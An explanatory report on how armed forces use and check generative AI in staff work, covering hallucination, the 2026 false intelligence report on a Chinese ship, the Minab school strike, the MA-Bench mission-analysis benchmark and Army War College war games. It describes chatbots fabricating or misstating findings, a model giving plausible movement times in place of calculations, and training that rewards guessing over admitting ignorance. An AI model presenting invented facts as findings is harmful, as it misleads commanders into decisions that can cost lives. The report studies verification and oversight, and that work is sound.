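# Generative AI in military staff work: how armed forces check the information it produces for planning and situational awareness

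## What military staffs produce, and what it means to rely on it

Staff work is the analysis, planning and writing that a military headquarters does so that its commander can make decisions. Armed forces now hand part of it to generative AI, software that produces new text or images from patterns it learned in training. Most of this software is large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Officers use it to summarise intelligence, draft reports and propose plans. Commanders still make the decisions, but they rarely read the raw material themselves. They act on what the staff gives them, so a headquarters needs a way to tell whether text written with AI's help is sound.

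Military use of generative AI has grown quickly, at least in the United States. The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, in December 2025. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. By September 2026, about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and roughly half a million used it nearly every day. At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. A day after Mazol spoke, the Pentagon's AI chief put use at up to 2 million people a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The 1.7 million and 2 million figures conflict, and the lower one is safer to quote. Neither figure separates operational staff work from back-office tasks.

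### What a headquarters staff does

A headquarters divides its staff into sections such as intelligence, operations, plans and logistics. Each section tracks its part of the situation and writes intelligence reports, briefs, orders and other staff products. The sections' common aim is situational awareness, an up-to-date understanding of where forces are, what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

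US Army sections do this partly through the running estimate, a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the staff can support the next one. Small Wars Journal (2025) published a complaint that staffs often give commanders raw data without analysis, when commanders need conclusions and recommendations, with the risks attached. The complaint fairly describes where the value of staff work lies. Collecting facts is easier than deciding what they mean and which of them matter, and a headquarters partly delegates that judgement when it asks a model for a summary.

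Planning builds on this understanding. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the staff begins with mission analysis, stating the problem, tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks. It then develops several courses of action (different ways to carry out the mission), and analyses and compares them. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into a plan.

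### From a patrol report to a decision

Intelligence work begins with a question. In an example from the UK's intelligence doctrine, *JDP 2-00* (2023), a commander wants to know where the enemy will attack from, and the staff narrows the question to what capability the enemy has to cross the river on the eastern flank.

At dawn a patrol sees six trucks carrying what look like bridge sections near a village east of the river. It radios in a raw report, which gives the time, the place and what it saw.

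An intelligence analyst compares the patrol's message with a drone image from the previous evening and with reference material on the enemy's engineer units. The analyst then writes in the daily intelligence summary that the enemy has probably moved a bridging company to the eastern flank. This statement is more useful than the patrol's message, but it also claims more. The analyst has inferred a company from six trucks and replaced the patrol's "what look like" with "probably". The statement may also be out of date by noon if the trucks drive away.

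The planners take the line into mission analysis. They can record it as a fact (the enemy has bridging equipment in the east) or as an assumption (the enemy will be able to bridge the river within two days). The choice matters because a staff is supposed to keep testing its assumptions but tends to stop questioning what it has recorded as fact. The planners then develop three courses of action, all of which depend on the patrol having identified the trucks correctly. One places the reserve behind the eastern river line, another holds the river lightly and prepares a counterattack, and a third strikes the trucks first.

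The staff tests each option, often by wargaming it against colleagues who play the enemy, and recommends the first. The commander agrees and moves the reserve east, which leaves the west less well defended. By this stage the patrol's message has been reduced to a few words on a slide, and the commander could not tell from them if the trucks were actually carrying scaffolding.

A staff can still plan without certainty. "All planning is based on imperfect knowledge and assumptions", according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook. Under *JDP 2-00*, commanders also have to make decisions using intelligence that may be inaccurate, incomplete or hard to corroborate. The staff owes the commander an honest account of how good the information is. Every step in the river case rewrote and shortened the material, and a language model can now do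 the rewriting at any step.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model calculates, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece is. The pieces, known as tokens, are words or parts of words. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

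Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Most systems draw at random from the more likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A second round of training rewards answers that people rate highly or that a program can check. This teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. Training also gives the model a great deal of accurate knowledge, because such knowledge helps it predict text.

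But the basic calculation has no step that checks a sentence against the facts. Suppose an officer asks where the bridging company has its headquarters, and none of the documents give a location. In most text, a place name follows such a question, so place names get high probabilities and the model may well supply one. The result is a hallucination, a fluent statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support. Training can make "the reports do not say" a more likely answer or a less likely one. If a scoring scheme gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model trained under that scheme learns to guess.

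Giving the model the relevant documents along with the question reduces errors, but it can still merge two units with similar names or drop the word "possibly". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) calls such results "credibly incorrect outputs" and warns that they may mislead people into poor decisions. They are hard for a headquarters to spot because a model's invented sentence usually reads just like the true ones around it, whereas a tired officer's draft often shows where the officer does not know something.

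### What staffs use the models for

Summarising is the most natural use. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot to condense a handbook and a mission report, and found that it kept the essential points through several changes of length and format. But when they repeated a conversation about possible uses on another day, they got a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason. Their version of Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, so the test is little evidence of how well current models summarise. The variation between runs is more likely to apply to current models, because it comes from drawing tokens at random.

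Time savings are easiest to see in drafting. A US Army team built an agent for the White House's World Cup task force that writes spot reports, which are short messages about a single event. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the team's leader said the agent cut a process of about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. That figure doesn't measure the reports' accuracy.

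Staffs can also use a model to combine sources, and the output may include new conclusions. MeriTalk quotes a software executive, Garrett Lee, on a hypothetical logistics system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment that appears in none of the files. Lee was worried about secrecy, because the assessment may be more sensitive than any of the data behind it. It is also harder to check, because an officer can't look it up and has to examine the inference itself.

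The most ambitious use is proposing courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that does this. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, expects such tools to speed up planning and give commanders more options. The article's main warning is against relying too heavily on what a system can count, since morale, surprise and the enemy's reactions are hard to measure. In the river case, a model could generate ten courses of action in a minute, but all ten would rest on the same assumption about the trucks.

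### Information integrity, and the difference between secure and true

A staff product has information integrity when its statements are accurate, complete enough for the decision, traceable to sources, and qualified where they are uncertain. A product can fail any one of these criteria while meeting the others.

Accuracy is the simplest quality. The summary is accurate if there were six trucks and they carried bridge sections. Completeness is harder to judge because every summary leaves things out. A summary is complete enough if nothing it omits could have changed the decision. Suppose it reports the trucks correctly but omits a second patrol, which watched the same road all day and saw only civilian lorries. Every sentence is true, but the commander is still misled. Someone who reads only the summary has little chance of noticing the omission.

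Traceability means that an officer can follow a line in the summary back to the patrol's message and see what people or software did to the information on the way. The record of those steps is the information's provenance. Without it, nobody can check the line efficiently, and three documents that repeat one patrol's message can look like three independent confirmations.

*JDP 2-00* distinguishes probability, which is how likely an event is, from confidence, which is how robust the analyst thinks the assessment is. An analyst might judge an enemy crossing likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one sighting. British intelligence staff must also state the gaps in their knowledge so that the commander can give the assessment its proper weight. A summary that changes "may cross" to "will cross" misstates the uncertainty, even if the enemy does cross.

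Computer-security specialists use the word "integrity" more narrowly, to mean that nobody has altered the data without permission. A common test is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, so a match shows that the file is the one its author saved, but not that its contents are correct.

During the Vietnam War, long before language models, American commanders reported enemy dead as a measure of progress. Gallitelli describes how units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors. Even perfect data security would not have corrected these figures, because they were false when the units wrote them. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

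Encryption and access controls on a secret network protect hallucinations as well as facts. Security helps keep a model's output accurate, since an intruder who tampers with the model's data can make the output wrong, but it is not enough. The UK Ministry of Defence makes users of everyday AI tools responsible for both "maintaining security and checking the output".

### Verification, testing, accreditation and assurance

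Verification means checking a particular statement or output against evidence independent of the model that produced it. An officer who opens the patrol's message and finds the six trucks in it has verified that the summary reports the message correctly. Asking the same model whether it is sure is not verification, because it adds no independent evidence. Engineers use the word differently, to describe a check on the system. For the UK Ministry of Defence, verifying an AI system means demonstrating that it meets its requirements, and validating it means demonstrating that it meets the user's needs. A summarising tool could pass both checks and still produce an incorrect summary.

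Testing measures how a system performs over a set of tasks. A team might have the tool summarize 200 old patrol reports and find that it left an important caveat out of six summaries, a rate of 3 percent. The headquarters then knows roughly how often to expect this error with similar reports, but not which summaries will contain it. The rate may also differ for reports in another language or from another kind of unit.

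Accreditation for classified data is official permission to run a system on a network that holds secrets. It covers who can log in, where the data goes and how well the system resists intruders. Harper reported that the Pentagon plans to put commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. An accredited model could still produce wrong information, such as placing the bridging trucks on the wrong bank of the river.

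Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can examine, that a system or product is fit for a stated use. It draws on all of the above. For the summarising tool, the evidence might be the test results, a log of the lines that analysts verified, the security approval and the operators' training records. The stated use might be drafting the daily summary from English-language patrol reports, with an analyst checking every line about enemy positions. This evidence would barely support using the tool to propose courses of action.

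### How much confidence is enough

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules require confidence in an AI system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". The ministry gives no numerical scale and leaves the judgement to the risk owner, the named person who accepts the consequences of relying on the system. That person must keep judging the evidence for as long as the system is in use. The rules cover software that helps to develop courses of action, but not common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk.

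This seems right as a principle, and it spares a headquarters from demanding the same proof for a newsletter as for an attack plan. But two risk owners can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it is enough. Reliance can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose the analyst in the river case had used a model to draft the line about the bridging company as background, and had only glanced at it because little depended on it. A planner then copies the line into the mission analysis as a fact, and two days later the commander moves the reserve because of it. The evidence that the model is reliable has not changed since the first morning, and nobody decided that it was enough for this use.

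## How a chatbot's error became an intelligence report: the Chinese ship case of 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the boarding was due to start. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

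This is probably the clearest public example of a model's error passing through staff work and almost leading to action. Nobody has published the intelligence report, so any account of what its readers could see is partly inference from CNN's description.

### From the cargo list to the false finding

The case began with the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which follows CNN's account closely. The intelligence reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, so the analyst may have had only another unit's description of the manifest.

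The chatbot combined open-source intelligence (from public material) with secret signals intelligence (from intercepted communications) and answered that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst had more information than anyone later in the chain, including the question, the answer and the fact that a machine had written it. The analyst could also have made the easiest check by getting the manifest and finding the line the answer referred to.

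Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the secret and public material. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot drew on signals intelligence in government holdings. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst feeding the combined material to the chatbot. Most retellings follow the first version. The difference matters for checking, because an analyst who supplies the documents can compare the answer with them. If the chatbot searched the databases itself, the analyst may not have known which intercepts it used unless it listed them.

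The reports also leave unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made, since they describe what could be quite different errors. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* describes invented cargo details, while CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material.

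Suppose the manifest listed industrial vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. The chatbot could have made up a line about centrifuge parts, which anyone who opened the manifest would have caught within a minute. But it could also have combined the real line about pumps with a public article about their use in enrichment and an intercept that mentioned the ship's owner, and presented the result as a finding. All three sources would then be genuine, and the error would lie in the inference drawn from them. Someone who opened the manifest would find the pumps listed, and would need a specialist in nuclear trade to tell them that a shipment of pumps proves very little.

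### How the standard format hid the chatbot

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. As far as anyone has reported, the second step added no new falsehood, but it may have done more than the first to spread the error.

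Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows that a machine produced it, and most users have seen a chatbot get something wrong. The Polish technology site CHIP describes the next step as a kind of "authority laundering". Its *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) argues that the next recipient sees a document in the proper form, which has passed through an analyst and arrived where reliable information normally arrives.

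This trust in the format wasn't foolish. Writing a proper intelligence report used to take training and time, so the form was some evidence that a competent person had thought about the content. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

odds after seeing the form = odds before × P(proper form | careful work) / P(proper form | careless work)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 percent of careful reports and 30 percent of careless ones once had the proper form. Seeing that form multiplied the odds of careful work by about 3.2, which raised a reader's confidence from 50 to 76 percent. If a model formats every report, 95 percent of careless ones have the proper form too. The multiplier falls to 1, and the reader's confidence should stay at 50 percent. Readers who formed their habits before the change will probably still feel 76 percent sure.

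The new format also left out the conversation, so readers of the finished report could not see how the analyst had worded the question. "Could this cargo be part of a nuclear programme?" is likely to get a different answer from "What is this cargo?" Readers also could not see whether the chatbot's first answer had included a "may" or "possibly" that the second pass dropped. Nobody has published the wording of either exchange, so it is impossible to say whether either problem occurred here.

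A second analyst could have caught the error before release by checking the claim about the cargo against its source material. TechRadar notes that it is not publicly known which checks, if any, the report went through. A reviewer who read only the finished document would have found little to object to, because language models are good at producing the right headings and tone.

Specific disclosure would also have helped. Officials learned of the AI's part only when they examined the report closely, which suggests either that the report didn't mention a chatbot or that nobody noticed the mention. A sentence such as "a chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest and two intercepts; no analyst has confirmed this" would have shown every reader which claim to check. A general "AI-assisted" label is much weaker, because it would apply equally to a report with AI-corrected punctuation and one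 in which AI had invented a nuclear shipment. Such a label could also soon appear on a large share of the department's documents, since generative AI is now in daily use there.

### From the report to the boarding party

The report circulated across the US military, and commanders treated its alarming claim as accurate. It was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Commanders could not see the chat, and many of them probably could not have opened the intercepts either, because militaries restrict raw signals intelligence to a small number of people.

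These readers could still have asked the analyst how anyone knew what the cargo was, or asked an agency that tracks nuclear trade to examine the manifest independently. The planners could have recorded the cargo's identity as an assumption to confirm before the boarding. There is no public evidence on whether anyone tried any of this early on.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. People who joined at this stage had even less information than the report's first readers. A pilot ordered to fly towards the ship would reasonably assume that somebody had checked the reason, and the size of the operation made the claim seem better supported than it was.

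Just before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an article in the Argentine outlet Perfil, adds that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies there. If this is right, the check that stopped the operation was much the same as the one the analyst could have made at the start. It would have needed a few minutes then, and no aircraft would have taken off.

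The most important unknown in this part of the story is what prompted the officials to look. If procedure required a review of the source material before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though late, but if one officer happened to have a doubt, the military was lucky. The target may also have mattered. Boarding a Chinese ship is so politically dangerous that people have good reason to double-check the intelligence, but they might never have double-checked a false report that only sent a drone to photograph a freighter.

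Militaries often describe their main safeguard as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person stands between the software's output and any action. CHIP points out that this condition held throughout. A person asked the question and sent out the report, other people prepared the operation, and people found the error and stopped it. CHIP concludes that the safeguard formally worked but that the error got too far for the earlier stages to be reassuring. That seems fair, because most of the people involved before the final check were looking at a document that gave them no reason to doubt it.

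### How strong the evidence is

Everything public about the ship comes from a single news story with unnamed sources. Many outlets have repeated it without adding independent confirmation. In the paragraphs that Slashdot quotes, four sources said the military made plans to intercept the vessel. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, plus another source, said aircraft were in the air. A single source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

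Some retellings lost these distinctions. Ynetnews attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express and TechRadar each divide the two quotations between two people, which makes one source's strong opinion look like two sources agreeing. None of this changes the main story, but journalists can blur the strength of evidence without AI, just as a summarising model can.

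The remark about a war deserves particular caution. A boarding would clearly have been a serious incident, but Perfil notes that too little information is public to tell whether it would have led to a clash between the two countries.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the analyst used GenAI.mil but gives no evidence of it. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, whether the chatbot was commercial or government would matter more for secrecy than for accuracy. Accuracy would depend more on the model's age, because newer models make fewer errors of this kind. Without knowing which model the analyst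 used, nobody can say how likely a current one would be to repeat the mistake.

The ship's name and the exact date are also unpublished, and it is unclear whether the analyst suspected an error. The Maritime Executive writes that the analyst missed it, while TechRadar leaves the question open.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Engadget also asked the Defense Department for comment and had received no answer when it published *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

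Nobody has published a count of AI errors caught or missed, so the evidence on how often this happens is limited to informed opinion. One of CNN's sources said that the hallucination was not an isolated incident in the intelligence community, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Some longer-serving officials, including supporters of military AI, told CNN that the technology had put pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence faster. Several sources worried that younger analysts trust the tools too readily, an instance of automation bias. Officials also said that the government has no single standard for verifying AI output.

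### The school at Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the same war, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, gives the death toll as nearly 200 children and adults. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, put the number of children killed at 123.

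The reported causes of the Minab and Chinese ship cases are different, although American politicians have often mentioned them together as failures of military AI. On Minab, one report relays CNN's earlier account that American commanders ignored a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date, and that an inquiry's initial findings pointed to old information used to prepare the target list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified one of the targets as a school.

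A commander who reads a warning and carries on has made a bad judgement. If the warning stays in one analyst's files and never reaches the database that the targeting staff use, the organisation has failed to pass on a correction, and a commander can't make up for that by reading the target list more carefully. Either way, somebody in the military had the correct information, but the target list did not reflect it.

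The Pentagon had not released its conclusions by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so the "initial findings" are a press account of an unpublished inquiry. In September three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the ship. Their letter is an official document, but its evidence on both cases comes from press reports, so it does not confirm those reports. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

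The role of AI at Minab is in dispute. The senators cite reports that "an AI-targeting platform" relied on outdated geographical data. Raskin and Garcia are more cautious about whether a chatbot was involved. In their letter to President Trump, which appears in FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they write that "if" the military killed schoolchildren on a chatbot's faulty advice, Americans have a right to know.

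There is better evidence that AI contributed to the campaign as a whole. The Conway Daily Sun, citing The Washington Post, describes the military using Anthropic's Claude with Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to identify and prioritise targets. The US struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This doesn't establish that either product helped select the school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

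The old data on the school would also have misled a staff working with paper maps, but AI could still have made things worse by speeding up the work. A campaign with a thousand targets in 24 hours needs a great many people to recheck old entries, even when teams work in parallel and prepare many targets before the war. There may not have been enough of them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He also said, as The Decoder reports, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

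### A false statement added, a true one lost

A headquarters needs different checks to catch false claims, like the one in the intelligence report in the ship case, and missing facts, like the one that, if the press accounts are right, was left off the target list at Minab.

Tracing a statement back to its source is a good way to catch an added falsehood. An officer who traced the words "nuclear weapons components" back to the manifest would have found either no such entry or an entry that didn't support the claim. The officer also knows when the job is done, because a report with 20 statements needs 20 traces.

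Tracing information to its source can fail completely to catch something that was once true but no longer is. For example, an officer might trace a target list's entry for a military building to a genuine survey from years earlier. The survey does describe a military building, so the trace succeeds, but the building is now a school. To find the error, the officer has to notice the survey's date and then look for something newer, without knowing whether it exists. That search could go on indefinitely, so someone has to decide how much searching is enough for a decision of this weight. When an analyst learns that the building has become a school, every list that used the old survey also needs to change.

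Language models can cause both errors, since a model summarising a file can invent a cargo as easily as it can leave out the one important note. They could also help prevent the second, because software can search thousands of records for anything newer than the survey, which few officers have time to do.

In their letter, the senators ask for standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That rule would have covered the ship case but might not have covered the school case, because an outdated entry that a person typed correctly years ago isn't an AI-generated error.

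## How reliable AI-generated plans are: errors, omissions and false certainty

A model can make more kinds of mistakes in a plan than in a report, because a plan contains calculations, limits and judgements as well as facts. Suppose the planners in the river case ask a model to draft both the mission analysis and the plan for moving the reserve east.

The draft could rely on an invented fact, such as a second bridge that doesn't exist. It could also contain a wrong calculation, such as one that puts the whole reserve in position after two hours. If the reserve has 120 vehicles and each takes up 100 metres of road, the column is 12 kilometres long. At 20 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle covers the 40 kilometres to the river in two hours, but the last one arrives 36 minutes later.

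An omission leaves nothing on the page to correct. For example, a draft might never mention the bridge on the eastern road, even though the engineers' annex gives it a limit of 40 tonnes and the reserve's tanks weigh 60. A draft can also create false certainty by dropping a single word. If an analyst wrote that the enemy had "probably" moved a bridging company, the draft might list the move as a known fact. A draft can also breach a stated limit, such as a ban from higher headquarters on artillery fire within 500 metres of a village. The commander then can't choose a course of action that shells the trucks there, however well it would work.

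### MA-Bench, a test of mission analysis

The most detailed public measurement of such errors comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. In it, twenty models carried out mission analysis for ten fictional crises. For each crisis, planning experts wrote ten to twelve documents of the kind a real staff receives, such as the order, an intelligence summary, lists of forces and the commander's guidance. The longest set runs to about 243,000 characters. The experts deliberately left some reports unconfirmed and some figures in conflict. Each model had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words, roughly the length of a brief by a human staff.

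The experts also wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for grading the briefs. Of these, 1,100 describe something a sound brief should contain, and 157 describe a specific mistake. In one scenario, the United States has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians, and the staff must also plan for regime change in case the national leadership later orders it. One item checks whether the brief points out the tension between these two tasks and keeps them apart.

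A critically important requirement is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a useful detail 2. An ordinary mistake costs 5 points and a critically detrimental one costs 9. The score is:

score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / (total points for all requirements)

Suppose a scenario has five requirements worth 9, 9, 5, 5 and 2 points, for a total of 30. A brief that meets one of the 9s, one of the 5s and the 2 scores 16/30, or 0.53. If the brief also presents the bridging company's move as a known fact, and the experts had marked doing so as critically detrimental, it loses 9 points, more than half its score, and drops to 7/30, or 0.23. A perfect brief scores 1, and one that loses more points than it earns scores below zero.

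### What the models got wrong

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and scored 0.57. The 62 percent includes credit for mistakes it avoided. It met 59 percent of the requirements, so about two-fifths of what the experts wanted was missing from its briefs. The weakest of the sixteen main models scored 0.30. (The other four were lesser versions of models in the main group, which the team added to see how much a stronger model helps.)

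Briefs met fewer requirements when the task called for judgement rather than finding facts. Across the main models, they met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer a judgement that no document stated. The models did best on the limits set by higher headquarters, at 72 percent, and worst at working out what the commander still needed to know before deciding, at 31 percent. This weakness is worrying because commanders won't send anyone to find information they don't know they need.

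About 60 percent of the missed requirements were plain omissions. One brief by Claude Opus 5 shows how an omission can get past a reviewer. A source document named seven governments that had offered help, among them Jamaica, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The brief cited the relevant paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". Anyone checking the citations would have found them correct, but a staff officer wouldn't have known which embassies to call. Another of the model's briefs on the same scenario named all seven governments, so the model could find the names but didn't always include them.

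MA-Bench is good evidence that models leave a lot out, but much weaker evidence about how much they make up. Only 1.6 percent of the missed requirements involved incorrect or unsupported content. This is not a hallucination rate, because each requirement is for something to be present, so most failures are bound to be absences. The judge also never saw the source documents, so an invented bridge would not have lowered a brief's score unless an expert had written a requirement about it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations, and 28 percent fitted no category.

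The experts' list of mistakes gives a better view of false certainty. Each model's briefs contained between 3.1 and 5.0 of these mistakes on average, and roughly half of those were critical. In one scenario, the intelligence summary blames an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief that states the proxy's guilt as fact loses 9 points. Models made the highest share of the listed mistakes, 44 percent, in the section for known facts, where this kind of error is easiest to make. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes of any model but came fifth on the overall score, so a headquarters that wants completeness might choose a different model than a headquarters that mainly wants to avoid overstatement.

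Some of the omissions come from the length limit. The team cut off everything after 3,000 words, and 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs ran over. Without the limit, the average model's score rose by about 0.10 and Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.51 to 0.70, so the models could evidently produce more of the answer than they fitted into 3,000 words. But choosing what to include is a large part of staff work, and few commanders would read GPT-6 Astra's unlimited briefs, which averaged about 7,000 words. The two weakest areas were also weak in briefs that never reached the limit. Raising the models' reasoning effort, which gives them longer to work before answering, changed scores by no more than 0.08 and sometimes lowered them.

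A content filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 partway through nine of its fifty briefs, including every brief on one of the crises. A headquarters would want to discover this kind of failure before a real crisis.

### How far to trust the grading

Another model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs. To check it, four planners with formal military education in joint operations graded a sample of 190 items. They split evenly on 26 of these. On the other 164, the model agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

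κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would have produced about 52 percent agreement, so the model's 78 percent agreement with the majority of planners gives a chance-corrected score of (0.78 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.54. The planners averaged only 0.43 when compared with one another, but that comparison favors the model because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one person. When the team compared each planner with the majority of the other three, the planners averaged 0.52 and the model 0.46. The model is therefore a slightly worse grader than a typical planner, and the planners themselves often disagreed about what a brief had achieved.

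The count of mistakes is less reliable than the count of omissions. On 22 items about critically detrimental mistakes, the planners judged that the brief had avoided the mistake in 91 percent of cases, but the grading model judged so in only 55 percent. This suggests that the grading model counts too many mistakes, although the sample is tiny and the wording confused the graders, since a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present. The ranking of the tested models is more reliable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded every brief and produced almost the same ranking.

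MA-Bench has no human-written briefs for comparison because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Without them, nobody can say whether a real staff would do better than 62 percent, worse, or about the same.

The main authors work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US military. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* advertises the company's skill in training, testing and evaluating models, so the company gains if defence customers conclude that general-purpose models need more of this work. This is a reason for care, but the team has published the scenarios, items, briefs and every grade, so a sceptic can check the work fairly easily.

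### The Army War College war games

The US Army War College tried Donovan, a generative AI system made by Scale AI, in a week-long war game at secret level in late May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that when staff officers needed movement times, Donovan produced a plausible figure instead of calculating one. It reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable, and it couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless someone managed its memory. The programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay for fixes, so the system's performance didn't improve.

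This is useful evidence about kinds of error, but Wilcox and Pfaff give no counts, so it doesn't show how often a movement time was wrong or by how much. A fairly obvious remedy for the weakness in arithmetic is to have the model pass calculations to an ordinary calculator program.

*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts operations orders for Army training. Its model also had trouble with geography, confusing directions and misreading the layout when the terrain was described in words. It did better with simplified maps that showed only the relevant units, routes and obstacles. An officer who types "the village is east of the river" into a chat window may be using the format that the model handles worst.

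Two later exercises at the college showed how a flawed plan affects the people who receive it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a Pacific war game on 18 July 2025 in which one team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game as a result.

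On 1 July, student strategists wrote US policy for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyber-attack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by its design, can't reason about situations without precedent. That conclusion goes much further than the evidence. The students also missed Taiwan, which doesn't show that people are incapable of such reasoning. Donovan was running GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The newer models in MA-Bench met a third of the requirements that no document stated, which is a poor rate but hard to reconcile with a complete inability. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it is more useful as a warning about what can happen in a planning room than as a finding about models in general.

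### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Militaries publish few tests of software that generates courses of action, partly because of secrecy, as *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) points out. The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments are an exception, and their results look far better for the software. In these experiments, software teams build planning tools quickly, and military personnel work on the same kinds of problem with and without them.

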